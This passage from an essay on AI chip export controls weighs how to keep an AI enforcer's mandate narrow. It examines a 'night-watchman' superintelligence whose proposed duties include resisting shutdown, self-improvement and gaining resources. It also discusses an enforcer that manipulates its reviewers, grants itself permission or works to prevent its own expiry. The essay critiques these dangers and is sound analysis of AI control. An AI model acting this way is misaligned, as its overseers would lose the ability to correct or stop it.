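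Defenders of the controls reply that the aim never changed. In The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025), Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, says the chip controls had all been about stopping China from building AI models that threaten the United States and its allies. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the worldwide rule essential for curbing smuggling. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that removing most controls on other countries would allow large-scale smuggling to continue, and that negotiating with each country separately would require thousands of licensing decisions that the government lacked the staff to make. In November 2026, the chairman of a House committee on China welcomed the new rule as a way to close loopholes that China had used for years (Select Committee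 on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

Both sides can be right, because Estevez was describing the purpose of the controls and Ball was describing the powers they required. The powers matter more for an enforcer's mandate, because misuse of an AI that watches data centres in every country would be just as dangerous whether its purpose was broad or narrow. The defenders argue persuasively that each new rule closed a real gap, but having a good argument for every step also makes the expansion harder to stop.

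A worldwide ban on large clusters might grow less in one respect, because a ban that applied equally everywhere would leave less to gain from moving chips between countries. The American rules let Malaysia buy chips that China could not, which gave smugglers a reason to move them from Malaysia to China. A worldwide ban would still have to cover smaller and smaller clusters as algorithms improved, and it would start with the worldwide reach that the American government tried to claim only after more than two years.

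### The night watchman as a test

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a more ambitious mandate for an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is still meant to be narrow. The name comes from the night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and prevents anyone else from taking over that role. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularized the idea. The AI version would keep the peace between countries and leave ordinary crime to their governments. In the proposed scenario, the United States and China agree to build it instead of racing each other.

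Its duties go a long way beyond controlling a chokepoint:

| Duty | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism | Watching the whole world, and destroying weapons if warnings fail |
| Prevent rival superintelligences | Stopping dangerous training runs, or auditing the systems they produce |
| Improve itself | Building the kind of AI that it stops others from building |
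| Preserve itself | Resisting shutdown or changes outside an agreed procedure |
| Prevent premature claims to space | Stopping countries that send out probes to colonize it |
| Prevent permanent lock-in, such as dictatorship enforced by AI | Judging which political changes are acceptable |
| Prevent underhanded negotiation, such as extortion | Judging which threats are fair |

Only the duty to prevent rival superintelligences resembles chokepoint control, and only while building one takes a large cluster. The next two duties in the table follow from it. A watchman that keeps the peace by being the strongest AI has to stop anybody from building a stronger one. Countries would resent a permanent limit on their own AI, so the watchman improves itself to raise the level it considers safe. That takes resources, which the essay suggests it could earn by taking part in the world economy. An opponent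 could defeat the arrangement by shutting the watchman down, so the watchman must prevent that too.

Instrumental convergence predicts that an AI would seek self-preservation, self-improvement and resources for itself. Here a well-meaning person has written all three into the AI's duties because each helps keep the peace. A designer could remove an enforcer's own desire for power and still give it the same powers through its instructions.

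The essay assumes that people have already learned to build AI they can trust. That assumption makes such broad powers easier to defend, but even a trustworthy watchman would affect matters outside its mandate. One commenter points out that countries now negotiate knowing that war is a last resort. If the watchman rules out war, its rules about what happens when talks fail will influence every agreement. For a world that does not fully trust its AI, the essay suggests a more conventional treaty under which countries check one another's training methods, which is much closer to a weak enforcer's job.

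### Confining the enforcer

Designers could use several methods to keep a mandate from growing. All of them become harder to maintain when a dangerous system needs fewer chips, because the ban can then fail even if the enforcer does exactly what its mandate allows.

The simplest way to keep the mandate narrow is a closed list of sites and actions. The enforcer might cover the advanced chip factories and the roughly 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. It could count chips, compare the count with a register, refuse a shipment and raise an alarm, with no physical connection to anything else. A list is not closed if one cabinet secretary can extend it, as with the list of countries in the November 2026 rule. A fixed threshold can also reach more people over time. Ball notes that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover much smaller companies.

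If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, then after 1.3 years 1,000 chips can do the work that now takes 10,000, and they fit in a building that isn't on the list. The enforcer would still report, truthfully, that every listed site was in order. Its overseers therefore need a separate estimate of how few chips a dangerous system takes. Once that number is too small to detect by monitoring the listed sites, they have to extend the list to as many as 30,000 data centres or admit that the ban no longer works.

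A closed list also makes it practical to use separate systems to decide, check and act, which the night-watchman essay proposes as a form of checks and balances. The checker can be a short program that compares each proposed action with the list, and the system that acts can reject any order the checker hasn't signed. Three copies of the same general AI would give much less protection, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. A vague mandate also needs a more intelligent checker. A simple program can tell whether a factory is on a list, but deciding whether an action "keeps the peace" takes as much judgement as choosing the action.

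When the list no longer covers the violators, the deciding system will propose more actions that the checker has to reject. Overseers may then blame the checker for the ban's failure. They could gradually loosen the checker until it approves most of what it once stopped. For the separation to last, overseers should have to make any changes to the public list rather than to the checker's program.

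Requiring human approval for anything outside the list is more flexible, which helps in unusual cases, such as when a factory has to move its machines after an earthquake. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion below *Task-directed AGI* that asking people about every important decision would soon become impractical, and preferred an AI that usually predicts what they would answer. That might work for an assistant, but an enforcer that predicts whether it has permission is in effect granting itself permission. Arbital also lists the danger that an AI will manipulate the people it consults. One precaution is to make the enforcer submit requests in the order they arise, so it can't search for ones its reviewers will wrongly accept.

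A weaker chokepoint would put more strain on reviewers because the enforcer would have more sites to watch. Suppose the enforcer makes 10 improper requests a year while watching 1,325 sites, and reviewers refuse 95% of them. About one gets through every two years. If it watches 30,000 sites and the requests grow in proportion, about 11 get through every year. Each approved exception can also become a precedent for the next. A limit on total exceptions would force reviewers to ask for a new mandate before the exceptions added up to a new mandate in practice.

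An expiry date makes the mandate end unless people renew it. For an AI enforcer, inaction should remove powers, unlike when BIS suspended its rule on affiliates until November 9, 2026, and the stricter rule would return unless the agency extended the suspension. A one-year mandate would end before sixfold annual gains had reduced 10,000 chips to 1,000, and overseers would have to consider the new situation before renewing it. The expiry date would also be safer if all the enforcer's tasks finished before it, since an agent that cares about next year's smuggling has a reason to prevent its own expiry.

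The mandate might expire just when violators are closest to success. Frightened governments could then renew it with far wider powers, as often happens with emergency laws. If every shipment needed the enforcer's signature, the chip trade would stop on the expiry date, and companies would press for renewal on almost any terms. Governments could prevent that stoppage by keeping enough trained customs officers to take over the checks.

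Finally, governments could require broad agreement to amend the mandate. The night-watchman essay proposes a consensus of the world's major powers, but doesn't name them because today's powers may not be important in a hundred years. Suppose that five powers must all agree, and that each independently has an 80% chance of accepting a sensible change and a 20% chance of accepting a dangerous one. A dangerous change then passes 0.03% of the time, but a sensible one passes only 33% of the time. In practice, the powers will not decide independently, since a frightening incident could persuade all five at once that the enforcer needs more authority.

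Requiring unanimous agreement for each reduction is too slow if the registration threshold has to fall every year. Letting any single power narrow the mandate would make authority easier to remove than to add, but it would also let a government that planned to cheat disable the enforcer first. A better compromise is to agree in advance on the reductions and a lower limit. The threshold might fall automatically each year from 10,000 chips to 1,000 and then stop. Even if the ban had begun to fail, the enforcer could not inspect sites below that limit, such as small businesses and university laboratories, until every member voted to allow it.
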